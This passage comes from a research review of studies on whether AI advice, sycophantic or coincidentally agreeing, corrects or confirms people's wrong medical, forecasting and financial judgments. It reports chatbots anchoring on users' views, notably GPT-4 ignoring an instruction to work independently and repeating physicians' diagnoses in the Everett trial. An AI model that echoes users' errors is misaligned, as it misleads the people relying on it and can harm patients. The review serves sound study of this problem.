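When Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots the full descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, because people often left out important symptoms. Fewer than 35% of participants named a relevant condition in their own answers.

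About half of the people who received a useful suggestion didn't use it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Sycophancy may have played some part. Several people asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the replies they got. But Bean and colleagues did not record what participants thought was wrong before they opened the chatbot, so the results do not distinguish someone who wrongly suspected stress and had the chatbot confirm it from someone who had no idea and picked stress from a list. Most of the loss seems to have come from missing details and unused advice, and both could still occur with a chatbot that was never sycophantic.

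The chatbots were also from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers say that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix them, since the old models already scored 95% when tested without human users.

An older study suggests that people would have done only slightly worse with no help at all. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (2021), Levine and Mehrotra asked 5,000 US adults to judge medical cases before and after an internet search. Searching made their diagnoses a little more accurate but did not change how well they chose the level of care. If the same holds for Bean and colleagues' control group, its advantage over the chatbot users came mostly from what people already knew,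 not from better sources.

### Symptom judgments recorded before the advice

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial that recorded people's first judgments. The 600 participants read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

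| Share of right choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases that needed a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases suited to self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to people who start out wrong. When a problem could safely be treated at home, about 85% of participants first chose more care than they needed. Many of them corrected their choice after advice from Ada. Almost nobody did after advice from ChatGPT, and about half of the few who had first chosen correctly changed their minds. The improvements on emergencies were not statistically significant, as few cases were emergencies.

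ChatGPT probably told most people to see a doctor, which is what most of them already thought. If so, it often confirmed wrong judgments in this trial, but none of those confirmations were sycophantic. The researchers had obtained ChatGPT's answer to each case in advance, with a prompt that didn't include the participant's judgment, so everyone with the same case saw the same advice. The two systems' different results show that an assistant's effect on decisions depends heavily on whether its errors match its users'. Cautious advice is sensible for a medical chatbot, but it can't correct users who are already too cautious.

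Kopka and colleagues also counted how many people with a wrong first judgment switched after correct advice, but these counts can't be right. They list 170 such people in the Ada group, when only about 141 of its 301 members began wrong. For ChatGPT, they report 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. The before-and-after totals don't have this problem. The trial had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the changes may have happened anyway. That is unlikely to explain the difference between Ada and ChatGPT, because the trial assigned people to them at random.

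The gains may be small because general chatbots may not be much better than their users at choosing the level of care. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that language models were 58% to 76% accurate at this task, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople. The accuracy formula from the formal models implies that when the difference is this small, even a perfectly candid assistant can't improve users' accuracy much.

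A registered trial listed by Syfrah could add better evidence. It randomly assigns laypeople to the chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine and compares their final diagnoses with the first guesses they made without help. If the chatbot group types its guesses into the conversation, researchers could also use the transcripts to count how often DeepSeek endorsed wrong ones.

### Forecasters

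Forecasting suits this kind of experiment because neither the person nor the AI can look up the answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six questions about future events, with an AI assistant available throughout. One assistant was instructed to follow the habits of very accurate human forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking its own reasoning for errors. Another was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened). The control group had a weaker chatbot that didn't offer numerical predictions or discuss forecasts.

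Both of the stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29% when one question with extreme results was excluded.

Even an assistant designed to give bad forecasts helped, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flawed advice can be better than none. But the overconfident assistant's bias didn't depend on what the user thought, so it would often have contradicted a user's mistake, whereas a sycophantic assistant would agree with it. As with the forgotten state tax, that disagreement can prompt someone to think again even when the assistant's number is wrong.

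The control group's weak chatbot also makes the result harder to interpret. If the chatbot distracted people, or its vagueness made them less careful, the stronger assistants would look better than they would in a comparison with no AI. Because participants could consult their assistant from the beginning, the comparison can't distinguish forecasts the AI corrected from forecasts it supplied in the first place. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether less skilled forecasters gained more, as users who are often wrong might, and found no consistent evidence that they did.

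### Investors

Conlon and Schwardmann's five financial tasks seem to be the only evidence on investment decisions that includes a no-AI comparison. Besides the portfolio and the tax bill, the tasks covered saving money for a week at 2% interest, forecasting the S&P 500 and paying extra to lease a fuel-efficient car. The participants were ordinary adults, not necessarily investors, and their choices were small or hypothetical.

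Choices on these tasks converged by 0.15 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and 0.12 with the more sycophantic one, though neither result is significant at the 5% level. People who had leaned toward higher answers, such as putting more in the stock fund or predicting larger gains, ended up 0.17 standard deviations lower after using the ordinary chatbot and 0.19 lower after using the more sycophantic one. People who had leaned toward lower answers hardly moved with either chatbot.

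On money questions, even a chatbot instructed to build people's confidence in their leaning seems to have reduced some of their enthusiasm. It is unknown whether this made them better investors, because the tax bill is the only one of the five tasks whose answer can be scored now.

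## Studies of clinicians whose error the AI happens to share

Most diagnostic AI works from an image or a patient's data and never receives the clinician's opinion, so any agreement with a wrong diagnosis is a coincidence. Studies of these systems can show how experts respond to false confirmation, but not how often a sycophantic assistant would give it.

### What a coincidence is worth

In the melanoma study, physicians' first diagnoses were right 66% of the time overall and 85% of the time (853 of 1,003) when the AI agreed with them. It was therefore fairly sensible for a physician to relax when the AI agreed, even though 131 shared errors went uncorrected.

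Agreement from a sycophantic AI would have been weaker evidence that a diagnosis was right. If the AI had seen the physicians' diagnoses and adopted them in half of the cases where it otherwise disagreed, only 74% of the diagnoses it agreed with would have been right.

Coincidental agreement isn't spread evenly across cases, though. In the study by Wies and colleagues, the AI erred about twice as often on lesions that physicians had got wrong as on those they had got right. They write that the AI's correctness and the clinicians' are independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnoses without AI, but this only ensured that the AI didn't influence those diagnoses.

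The AI shared the largest proportion of errors with the best physicians. The 15 who matched or beat the AI's accuracy made only 26 wrong first diagnoses, and the AI shared 13 of them. It shared 41 of the 145 made by the 20 weakest physicians. Presumably, lesions that very good dermatologists misdiagnose are hard for software too. These numbers are small, but they suggest that AI corrects a smaller share of mistakes for skilled people than for their weaker colleagues. A sycophantic assistant could produce a quite different pattern, because its agreement would depend on what the user said as well as on how hard the lesion was.

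Skill didn't help physicians much in noticing a shared error, either. The best physicians changed 1 of the 13 wrong answers they shared with the AI, and the weakest changed 4 of 41.

The physicians also rated their trust in the AI's advice on each lesion from 1 to 10, and Rosenbacke breaks the results down by that rating. When trust was above 8, physicians changed only 2.3% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI shared. When it was below 4, they changed half of them, but they also abandoned 40.5% of the right diagnoses that the AI agreed with, so distrust doesn't look like a remedy. Physicians with low trust seem to have been unsure about everything, and these lesions were harder to begin with. The rating may also partly reflect the decision, since someone who has just overruled the AI is unlikely to report high trust in it.

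In a bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), Victor Rosenbacke (a different Rosenbacke) analyzed 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. The dermatologists rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and even the most skilled quarter didn't reliably catch errors the AI shared. The data are probably the same as the melanoma study's, since that study had 109 clinicians and 4,905 is exactly 45 decisions for each of them, so the thesis shouldn't be counted as a replication.

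### Eleven physicians and ten children

Rosenbacke's own ear-infection study was designed to make false confirmation common. Eleven physicians each judged which of ten young children would keep getting ear infections, using seven risk factors such as family history, daycare and the number of earlier infections. They answered alone, then saw the AI's predictions, then a chart of how much weight the AI gave each risk factor, and could change their answers after each step. Rosenbacke told them to assume the algorithm met national guidelines, but it was right about only six of the ten children.

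| Wrong diagnoses | Alone | After the AI's prediction | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six children the AI got right (66 diagnoses) | 31 | 22 | 14 |
| Four children the AI got wrong (44 diagnoses) | 24 | 30 | 33 |
| All ten children | 55 | 52 | 47 |

When the AI made the same mistake as a physician, the physician almost never changed their answer. Physicians changed none of these 24 wrong answers after seeing the AI's prediction, and its wrong predictions led them to make six more errors. After seeing the AI's explanation, they changed only one of the 30.

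The interviews help explain why. Physicians compared the AI's weights with their own ranking of the risk factors and argued with it out loud when it disagreed with them, but mostly moved on when it agreed. As one of them said, "I don't change where I'm already correct."

This was a missed opportunity, because a physician and an AI can reach the same answer for different reasons. The chart showed that the AI gave earlier infections more than three times as much weight as breastfeeding. A physician who thought that was wrong had reason to doubt the AI's answer even where it matched their own. Only one physician went back to these cases, and they overruled a shared answer twice, once rightly and once wrongly.

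The zero out of 24 is less striking because the physicians also changed none of the 35 right diagnoses that the AI agreed with. All three rounds took place within one interview of 30 to 80 minutes, and people have little reason to change an answer that nothing has challenged since they gave it. In the melanoma study, where at least two weeks passed, physicians changed 13% of shared errors. The 24 cases also involve only four children, and one child accounts for nine of the cases.

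Rosenbacke reports that false confirmation made up two-thirds of all errors in the study, but errors that physicians started with and the AI then confirmed make up about half. The AI shared 33 of the 47 errors that remained at the end, but in nine or ten of those 33 cases the physician had started with the right answer and switched because of the AI, which is automation bias.

Even that figure depends heavily on the AI having been wrong about 40% of the children. The melanoma AI was wrong roughly half as often, and errors that clinicians shared with it and did not correct made up 131 of the 413 final errors, or about a third.

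Rosenbacke also says that false confirmation can reduce accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which is misleading because these physicians were already wrong before they saw the AI's answer. The AI's agreement lowers accuracy only when they would otherwise have found the mistake, and neither study had a group that looked again without AI.

### Counting tumor cells

On yes-or-no judgments, such as those about melanoma and recurrent infection, the AI either shares the clinician's mistake or doesn't, but on a numerical estimate it can be wrong by nearly the same amount as the clinician. Rosbach and colleagues studied this by having 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Twenty-five of the staff were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Genetic tests need enough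 tumor DNA to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may come back falsely negative.

The AI was a real cell detector, and colored dots showed which cells it had counted as tumor. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on the rest.

To study false confirmation, the researchers picked out estimates that were more than five points off in both sessions. They then divided these by how far the first estimate had been from the AI's, and calculated how much weight each number carried in the final estimate. (The 95% intervals in this table are approximate and come from the paper's standard errors.)

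| | First estimate within 15 points of the AI's | First estimate further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 (0.27 to 0.93) | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) |
| Weight of the person's first estimate | 0.25 (−0.04 to 0.54) | 0.47 (0.37 to 0.57) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Taken at face value, Rosbach and colleagues' results show that pathologists gave a wrong AI estimate more than twice the weight of their own when the two estimates were close, but weighted them almost equally when they were far apart. The pathologists were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs. The researchers conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

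### How well the tumor result holds up

The weights for close estimates are very uncertain, because it is hard to separate the influence of two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the first estimate was 60% and the AI's was 55%. Swapping the weights of 0.60 and 0.25 would change the predicted final estimate by less than two points. If the AI had said 20%, the same swap would change it by 14 points. The AI's weight was 0.17 higher for close estimates, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

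The way the researchers chose cases may also have created some of the difference, because they kept only final estimates that were wrong. For example, an image might have 40% tumor cells, and a pathologist might first say 70% while the AI says 42%. If the pathologist adopts the AI's figure, the final estimate is nearly right and the case drops out of the analysis, but if the pathologist sticks with 70%, it stays in. For close estimates, they also required the AI to be wrong. If the pathologist says 60% and the AI says 50% for the same image, a pathologist who adopts the AI's figure is still wrong, so the case stays in.

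The selection therefore removes some of the people who followed the AI most closely when its advice was far away, but keeps them when it was nearby. This would make the AI look more influential when its advice was close, even if pathologists treated all of its advice alike. The selection also removes anyone who recognized a shared error and reached the right figure, so the analysis can't show how often that happened.

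The study also did not randomize whether the AI agreed with the pathologist. They probably agreed more often on certain kinds of image, perhaps the clearer ones, and a clear image makes people confident with or without an AI. The pathologists also rated their confidence in the first session, but the paper reports only the ratings from the second. Comparing the two would have shown whether confidence rose after the AI agreed.

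The calculation would give the AI some weight even if the pathologists had ignored it completely, because an image packed with tumor cells leads to a high first estimate, a high AI estimate and a high second estimate.

The finding on time pressure needs a different interpretation from the paper's. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds. Under the countdown, the average reliance score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (p = 0.005, one-tailed). Rosbach and colleagues also found a weaker link between how close people's initial answers were to the AI's advice and how close their final answers were to it. They took this weaker link as a sign that time pressure reduces confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias takes over.

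But the weaker link may be the same increase in reliance measured another way. People finished with about 65% of their original gap from the AI without the countdown and about 56% with it. Moving further toward the AI leaves less of the gap, whether or not people favor advice that agrees with them. The paper doesn't compare the weights for close and distant advice separately, with and without the countdown, which would have been a better test.

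The increase in reliance is more believable because each person worked both with and without the countdown and the analysis used all 560 estimates. But the reliance score counts movement in any direction, so it could also rise if rushed estimates were just more erratic.

These pathologists also seem to have neither ignored the AI nor copied it, and to have felt surer of their wrong answers when it gave a similar one. Agreement plausibly increased the AI's influence, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did.

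Extra influence from the AI would not always do harm. If the correct figure is 40%, the pathologist estimates 60% and the AI estimates 50%, leaning toward the AI improves the pathologist's estimate. An assistant that adapted to the pathologist might answer 60% instead, which would remove that partial correction.

### Psychologists and a mock AI

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written cases, along with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted the AI more and were more inclined to accept its recommendations when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of recommendations that didn't match.

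A mock AI is useful here because the researchers control what it recommends, so agreement need not depend on how hard a case is for a real system. As Rosbach and colleagues describe the study, participants reported how likely they were to accept the recommendation. The result on acceptance is less informative than it looks, because even people with no bias would be more likely to accept advice that matched their own diagnosis. Rejecting that advice would mean rejecting their diagnosis too.

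The result on trust is harder to dismiss, but sensible reasoning could also explain it. A psychologist who is fairly sure of a diagnosis has some reason to trust an AI that reaches it independently. The psychologist would place the same trust in an assistant that had merely adapted to their view, but without good reason.

Bashkirova and Krpan suggest that practitioners could correct faulty recommendations, and the skepticism of self-described experts would help them do so. That skepticism offers no protection when the faulty recommendation matches what they already had in mind.

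People may prefer an AI that makes the same kind of mistakes they do. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with two equally accurate AIs, one of which made humanlike errors. Participants agreed more overall with the AI that made humanlike errors. The other AI would have been more useful to someone who starts out wrong, because it was more likely to be right where people tend to go wrong.

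### Letting chance decide who gets agreement

In the melanoma, ear-infection and tumor data, whether the clinician and the AI agreed depended partly on how difficult the case was. An experiment can avoid this by recording the clinician's first diagnosis and then randomly choosing whether the advice repeats it.

Two experiments described earlier come close to testing how agreement affects people who start out wrong. In the West Point study of aircraft pictures, chance decided which cadets who began wrong would hear their own mistake repeated, but the researchers didn't report those rounds separately. The quiz experiment that Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran registered also randomizes agreement, but it doesn't let participants revise their answers.

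A study could randomly assign clinicians whose first diagnosis was wrong to three groups. One would see advice that repeated the wrong diagnosis, another would see advice that gave the right one, and the third would look at the case again for the same amount of time without advice. If the first group corrected fewer errors than the third, the difference would be the harm done by agreement. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much a correct second opinion adds.

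## Randomized trials in which the AI sees the clinician's working diagnosis

A chatbot may learn the physician's diagnosis before giving its own, unlike the AIs in the previous section. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) interviewed trainee general practitioners in Germany, who typically worked out their own ideas first and then used a language model to verify or challenge them. One said they let themselves be inspired but not persuaded.

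Everett and colleagues ran what appears to be the only randomized trial that made handing over the diagnosis a fixed step.

### Two orders of work

The 70 participants were licensed US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were still residents. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For every case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from.

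Everyone used the same customized version of GPT-4. In the first-opinion group (27 physicians, 108 cases), physicians pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the second-opinion group (43 physicians, 146 cases), they answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering anything the physician had written, and then to produce a table of agreements and disagreements between the two analyses, with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could discuss the case further before submitting their final answers.

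| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

Both groups beat the 75% baseline, by 6.8 points when the AI went second (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and by 9.9 points when it went first (4.7 to 15). The AI-first group did 3.0 points better than the AI-second group (−1.7 to 7.6). The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

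The 75% is the average of the second-opinion group's own first answers, not a result from a separate control group. The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and the physicians might have improved some answers on a second look without any AI.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the customized workflow. They point to an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary version of the model. That comparison is suggestive, but 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

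### Final diagnosis and next steps

Four of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the answers that would affect a patient's care. On these, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second-opinion group (interval 1.1 to 16). The groups did about equally well on the other 15 points, which covered the three candidate diagnoses and the evidence for and against them.

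The 8.9-point estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. It comes from one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers tested it with a t-test, which treats every case as independent. But each physician contributed three or four cases, and the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five people. An analysis that accounted for this clustering would probably give a wider interval, which might include zero.

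If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Sycophancy may have made the AI less useful once it had read the physician's answers. Or physicians who saw the AI's analysis first may have deferred to it more, which would have helped them because the AI alone scored higher than they did.

Scoring the AI's own analyses in the second-opinion group would help show whether the AI became less accurate after seeing the physician's answers. If those analyses were as good as the ones it wrote without seeing the answers, the physicians' behavior would be the likelier explanation. The trial's score for the AI alone comes only from the first-opinion conversations, so it can't show which explanation is right.

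### How independent the AI's analysis was

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed from the transcripts that the AI seemed to ignore its instruction to work independently. The team then randomly sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and compared the AI's analyses with answers that physicians in the second-opinion group had written before consulting it. GPT-4o judged whether each of the physician's items appeared in the AI's list, in the same or equivalent words.

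| What the AI's analysis contained | AI had seen only the case | AI had also seen the physician's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

With 29 cases in each group, the top row represents 1 case against 14, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on next steps is weaker. The analysis was post hoc, prompted by what the facilitator had already seen, and covered only two of the six patients. But Lopez and colleagues later found the same pattern when they ran GPT-4o on physicians' answers for all six, so the AI's anchoring on clinicians is fairly well established.

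The overlap analysis can't show how often the AI endorsed a mistake, because it counts matches without recording which of the repeated diagnoses were wrong. Repeating the physician's diagnoses was not necessarily harmful. If the physician's three included the correct one, the AI was right to repeat it. If they didn't, the AI could still have put the correct diagnosis first and the physician's below it, although repeating all three left room for only two others in its list of five.

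The overlap makes the AI's agreement less informative than it looked. The comparison table labeled each diagnosis as coming from the clinician, the AI or both. A physician would naturally read "both" as two opinions reached separately, but in the second-opinion group that was often untrue. Yet 97% of that group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, about the same as the 96% in the first-opinion group.

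### What happened to imperfect first answers

For the second-opinion group, the paper reports how scores on the final diagnosis and next steps changed after the AI's advice:

| Change in score, out of 4 points | Cases |
|---|---|
| Up 4 | 8 |
| Up 3 | 5 |
| Up 2 | 16 |
| Up 1 | 23 |
| No change | 83 |
| Down 1 | 11 |
| Down 2 | 1 |

Scores therefore improved in 52 cases and worsened in 12. (The counts add up to 147, although the group completed 146 cases, so one of them is presumably off by one.)

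Most of the 83 unchanged cases were perfect from the start, so they had nothing to correct. Physicians had perfect scores in 61 cases before the AI's advice and 88 afterward. About 85 cases therefore started with something wrong or missing, and all 52 improvements must have come from these. The remaining 33 or so, about four in ten of the 85, did not improve.

In eight cases, the score for the final diagnosis rose from 0 (no credit) before the AI's advice to 4 (full credit) afterward. These cases are the best evidence that this kind of AI can correct someone who starts out wrong. The AI had normally read the clinician's wrong answer before giving its own, so anchoring on the clinician evidently didn't prevent correction in every case.

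Smaller changes are harder to interpret. A final diagnosis earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was plausible or too general, so a clinician might gain one point by naming the same disease more specifically, or just by choosing a better test.

The 33 imperfect answers that didn't improve could reflect sycophantic confirmation, mistakes the AI made independently, or correct advice the physician rejected. The change in score would be the same in all three cases.

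To tell these apart, researchers would need to know, for each case, whether the first diagnosis was right, what the AI said in that conversation, what it usually says about the same patient when nobody suggests a diagnosis, and whether the final diagnosis was right. The trial's researchers seem to have collected all of this. They kept full transcripts, and the first-opinion conversations show how the AI answered when it saw only the case. A few physicians in the second-opinion group sometimes pasted in the case without their answers, so an analysis would have to treat those conversations separately.

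Lopez and colleagues have already identified 25 sets of answers in which the physician had missed the correct diagnosis. Checking those physicians' final answers would give a small but direct count of how often the AI corrected, repeated or failed to change a wrong initial diagnosis.

### When the AI answered without seeing the diagnosis

In two other 2026 studies, physicians also answered, read an AI's suggestions and answered again, but every physician saw the same suggestions for a given case. These studies show how many wrong initial diagnoses physicians keep when the AI can't adapt its suggestions to their answers.

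Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, randomly assigned 97 participants, three-quarters of them nephrologists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases with or without AI. The participants completed 556 case evaluations. Those in the AI group entered up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answer once. The model almost certainly never saw their first diagnoses, because the paper calls the suggestions "frozen" and Tundra Space's copy of the trial registration, *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial*, specifies that each one appeared once and that nobody could modify it.

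Physicians with AI included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of their answers, compared with 37.2% for those without it. GPT-5 alone included it in 77.1%. The physicians had far more trouble accepting good advice than resisting bad advice. They corrected 85 (48%) of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 was right, while only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

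The trial also shows why before-and-after comparisons need a control group. Before seeing suggestions, the AI group was right 25.4% of the time, about 12 points below the group that worked without AI. The gap may be due to chance, or participants may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Either way, the AI group's 32-point improvement overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the two groups' final answers is a better estimate. If physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also tried less hard on their first answers, their 75% baseline was too low.

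The paper reports little about errors that GPT-5 shared with participants. Its percentages imply that the AI group gave about 268 answers, that roughly 200 of these were wrong at first, and that GPT-5 was also wrong in about 22 of those. The final totals imply that participants corrected at most one or two of the 22. But the number of shared errors is doubtful, because these figures would make GPT-5 right in 89% of the cases that participants initially got wrong, well above its 77.1% on the whole set.

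In the other study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians in China diagnosed 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. They diagnosed all 40 again the same day after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave one main diagnosis and five alternatives for each case. A researcher had queried the model once per case using only the description, so the model could not have seen any physician's answer. The study did not randomize the physicians and had no group that repeated the cases without AI.

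| First diagnosis | Right after AI | Wrong after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right (808) | 808 | 0 |
| Wrong (872) | 435 | 437 |

Physicians corrected half of their wrong diagnoses, leaving 437 uncorrected. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong for four of the 40 diseases, and with 42 physicians, those four account for at most 168 of the uncorrected errors. So in at least 269 cases, a physician read a correct main diagnosis from Claude and still gave a wrong one.

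Accuracy rose by roughly 25 points in both groups, but the senior physicians had fewer errors to correct, so they corrected a larger share of them, about 60% compared with about 46% for the less senior physicians. The senior physicians may have been better at recognizing a correct answer, though Li and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between the groups.

In one uncorrected mistake, Claude left asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder of the rib cage, out of its main answer but included it among its alternatives. Most senior physicians still diagnosed it correctly the second time. A list of alternatives can therefore help a clinician even when the AI's main answer is wrong, which is one reason it matters how many places on the list the AI fills with the clinician's own ideas.

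None of the 808 correct answers changed, which is remarkable because people usually change a few answers at random. The physicians probably remembered many of their first answers from earlier in the day. They had also worked without books or the internet, so the study measures how much the AI adds to memory alone.

### A control group that also looked again

Neither of these studies shows how many errors physicians would have fixed on a second attempt without AI. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included a control group for this in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to reassess five cases they had first diagnosed without help, using either an internet search alone or an internet search plus RaDaR, a language model trained to diagnose rare diseases. Of the 84 physicians, 76 finished.

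| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Right after reassessment | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong final diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

Almost all the physicians started with a wrong diagnosis. Assuming that few abandoned a right one, those with only the internet corrected about 19% of their errors, and those who also had RaDaR corrected about 42%. More than half of the corrections in the RaDaR group therefore seem to be due to the AI, and the rest would probably have happened with the internet alone. Both groups spent just under four minutes on a case, so extra time doesn't explain the difference.

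The last row shows that, among physicians who ended up wrong, those in the RaDaR group were much more likely to feel sure of their answer. Chen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the errors that remained in the two groups were different. Still, false confirmation would produce this pattern. Automation bias would too, if physicians replaced one wrong diagnosis with another that RaDaR suggested, and the figures don't separate the two explanations.

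Physicians used RaDaR interactively, so they could have entered their first diagnosis. But the trial randomized access to the model, not whether physicians entered that diagnosis, so it can't measure how much entering it matters.

### Two links in the argument

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) describes a loop in which a clinician's mistaken assumption shapes the model's answer, which is confident and so seems to confirm the assumption. The harm depends on both steps, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

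The first half has good support. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI reproduced physicians' lists despite an explicit instruction to work independently. The model tests described earlier also show that misleading input from a clinician can make a model's diagnoses less accurate.

The evidence for the second half is indirect. Physicians rarely corrected errors that an AI happened to share, but those studies had no comparison group that reviewed the case again without AI. Errors that persist after a physician talks to a chatbot don't establish it either, because reluctance to change a diagnosis may explain them as well as sycophancy does. In the nephrology and orthopaedic studies, about half of the wrong diagnoses persisted after advice from an AI that couldn't have adapted to them, and in most of those cases the AI had the right answer.

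No published trial appears to have randomly assigned an AI to agree with a clinician's wrong working diagnosis, but several come close. The trial with 44 physicians randomized whether the AI's recommendations contained planted errors, regardless of what the physicians believed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized test of a nudge meant to reduce automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) randomized whether physicians had AI help while they interviewed a simulated patient, and looked for final diagnoses that matched the AI's wrong suggestions. Such a match doesn't show whether the physician or the AI made the mistake first.

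A small change to the design used by Everett and colleagues would isolate the effect of showing the AI the physician's diagnosis. Their two groups differed both in who answered first and in whether the AI saw the physician's answer. A new trial could have every physician answer first, then randomize whether the AI receives that answer. If physicians who started out wrong corrected fewer errors when the AI had seen their diagnosis, the difference would measure the harm done by sharing it.

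## Tests of ways to keep the AI's advice independent of the user's view

The worker who arrives at $12,500 for the tax bill could leave that figure out of the chat. If the worker includes it, software could remove it before the message reaches the model, or the developer could instruct or train the model to correct it. Researchers have tested versions of all three approaches, but they have mostly measured models' answers and seldom people's decisions.

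### What the user can leave out or rephrase

Every test that compares a neutral question with one that contains a hint also measures how much a mistaken user would gain by asking neutrally. In Arvin's exam test, that gain was up to 15 points for GPT-4.1-nano.

An assistant can still pick up the user's view from stored information. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research from MIT and Penn State on assistants that store user profiles or details of past conversations. Over long conversations, these features often made models more likely to agree too much or to mirror the user's point of view. A worker who discussed the $12,500 last week may therefore need to start a new conversation with memory switched off to get independent advice.

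People who do want to mention their view can change how they phrase it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask don't tell* (2026) found that models were less sycophantic when asked to turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. This worked better than telling them not to be sycophantic. But "My tax comes to $12,500" could become "What does my tax come to?" or "Does my tax come to $12,500?", and the second still contains the mistake. Arvin's hints, which included questions like "Is it C?", still pulled models toward wrong answers.

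Having the user admit doubt also seems to help. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input and tested it on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading input had cut the share of GPT-5's lists that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and had cut the share for each of the other two models by about 3 points. The statement reversed these losses in all three models and preserved the benefit of expert input.

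The recovery was incomplete, because GPT-5 and Gemini became little or no better at ranking the correct diagnosis first. A physician who reads only the first diagnosis would hardly notice the difference.

It is less clear whether users should give their reasons, because doing so had opposite effects on two models. When a clinician backed a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time if the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% if not. Sonnet 4.5 did so 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without.

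### Telling the model to watch for mistakes

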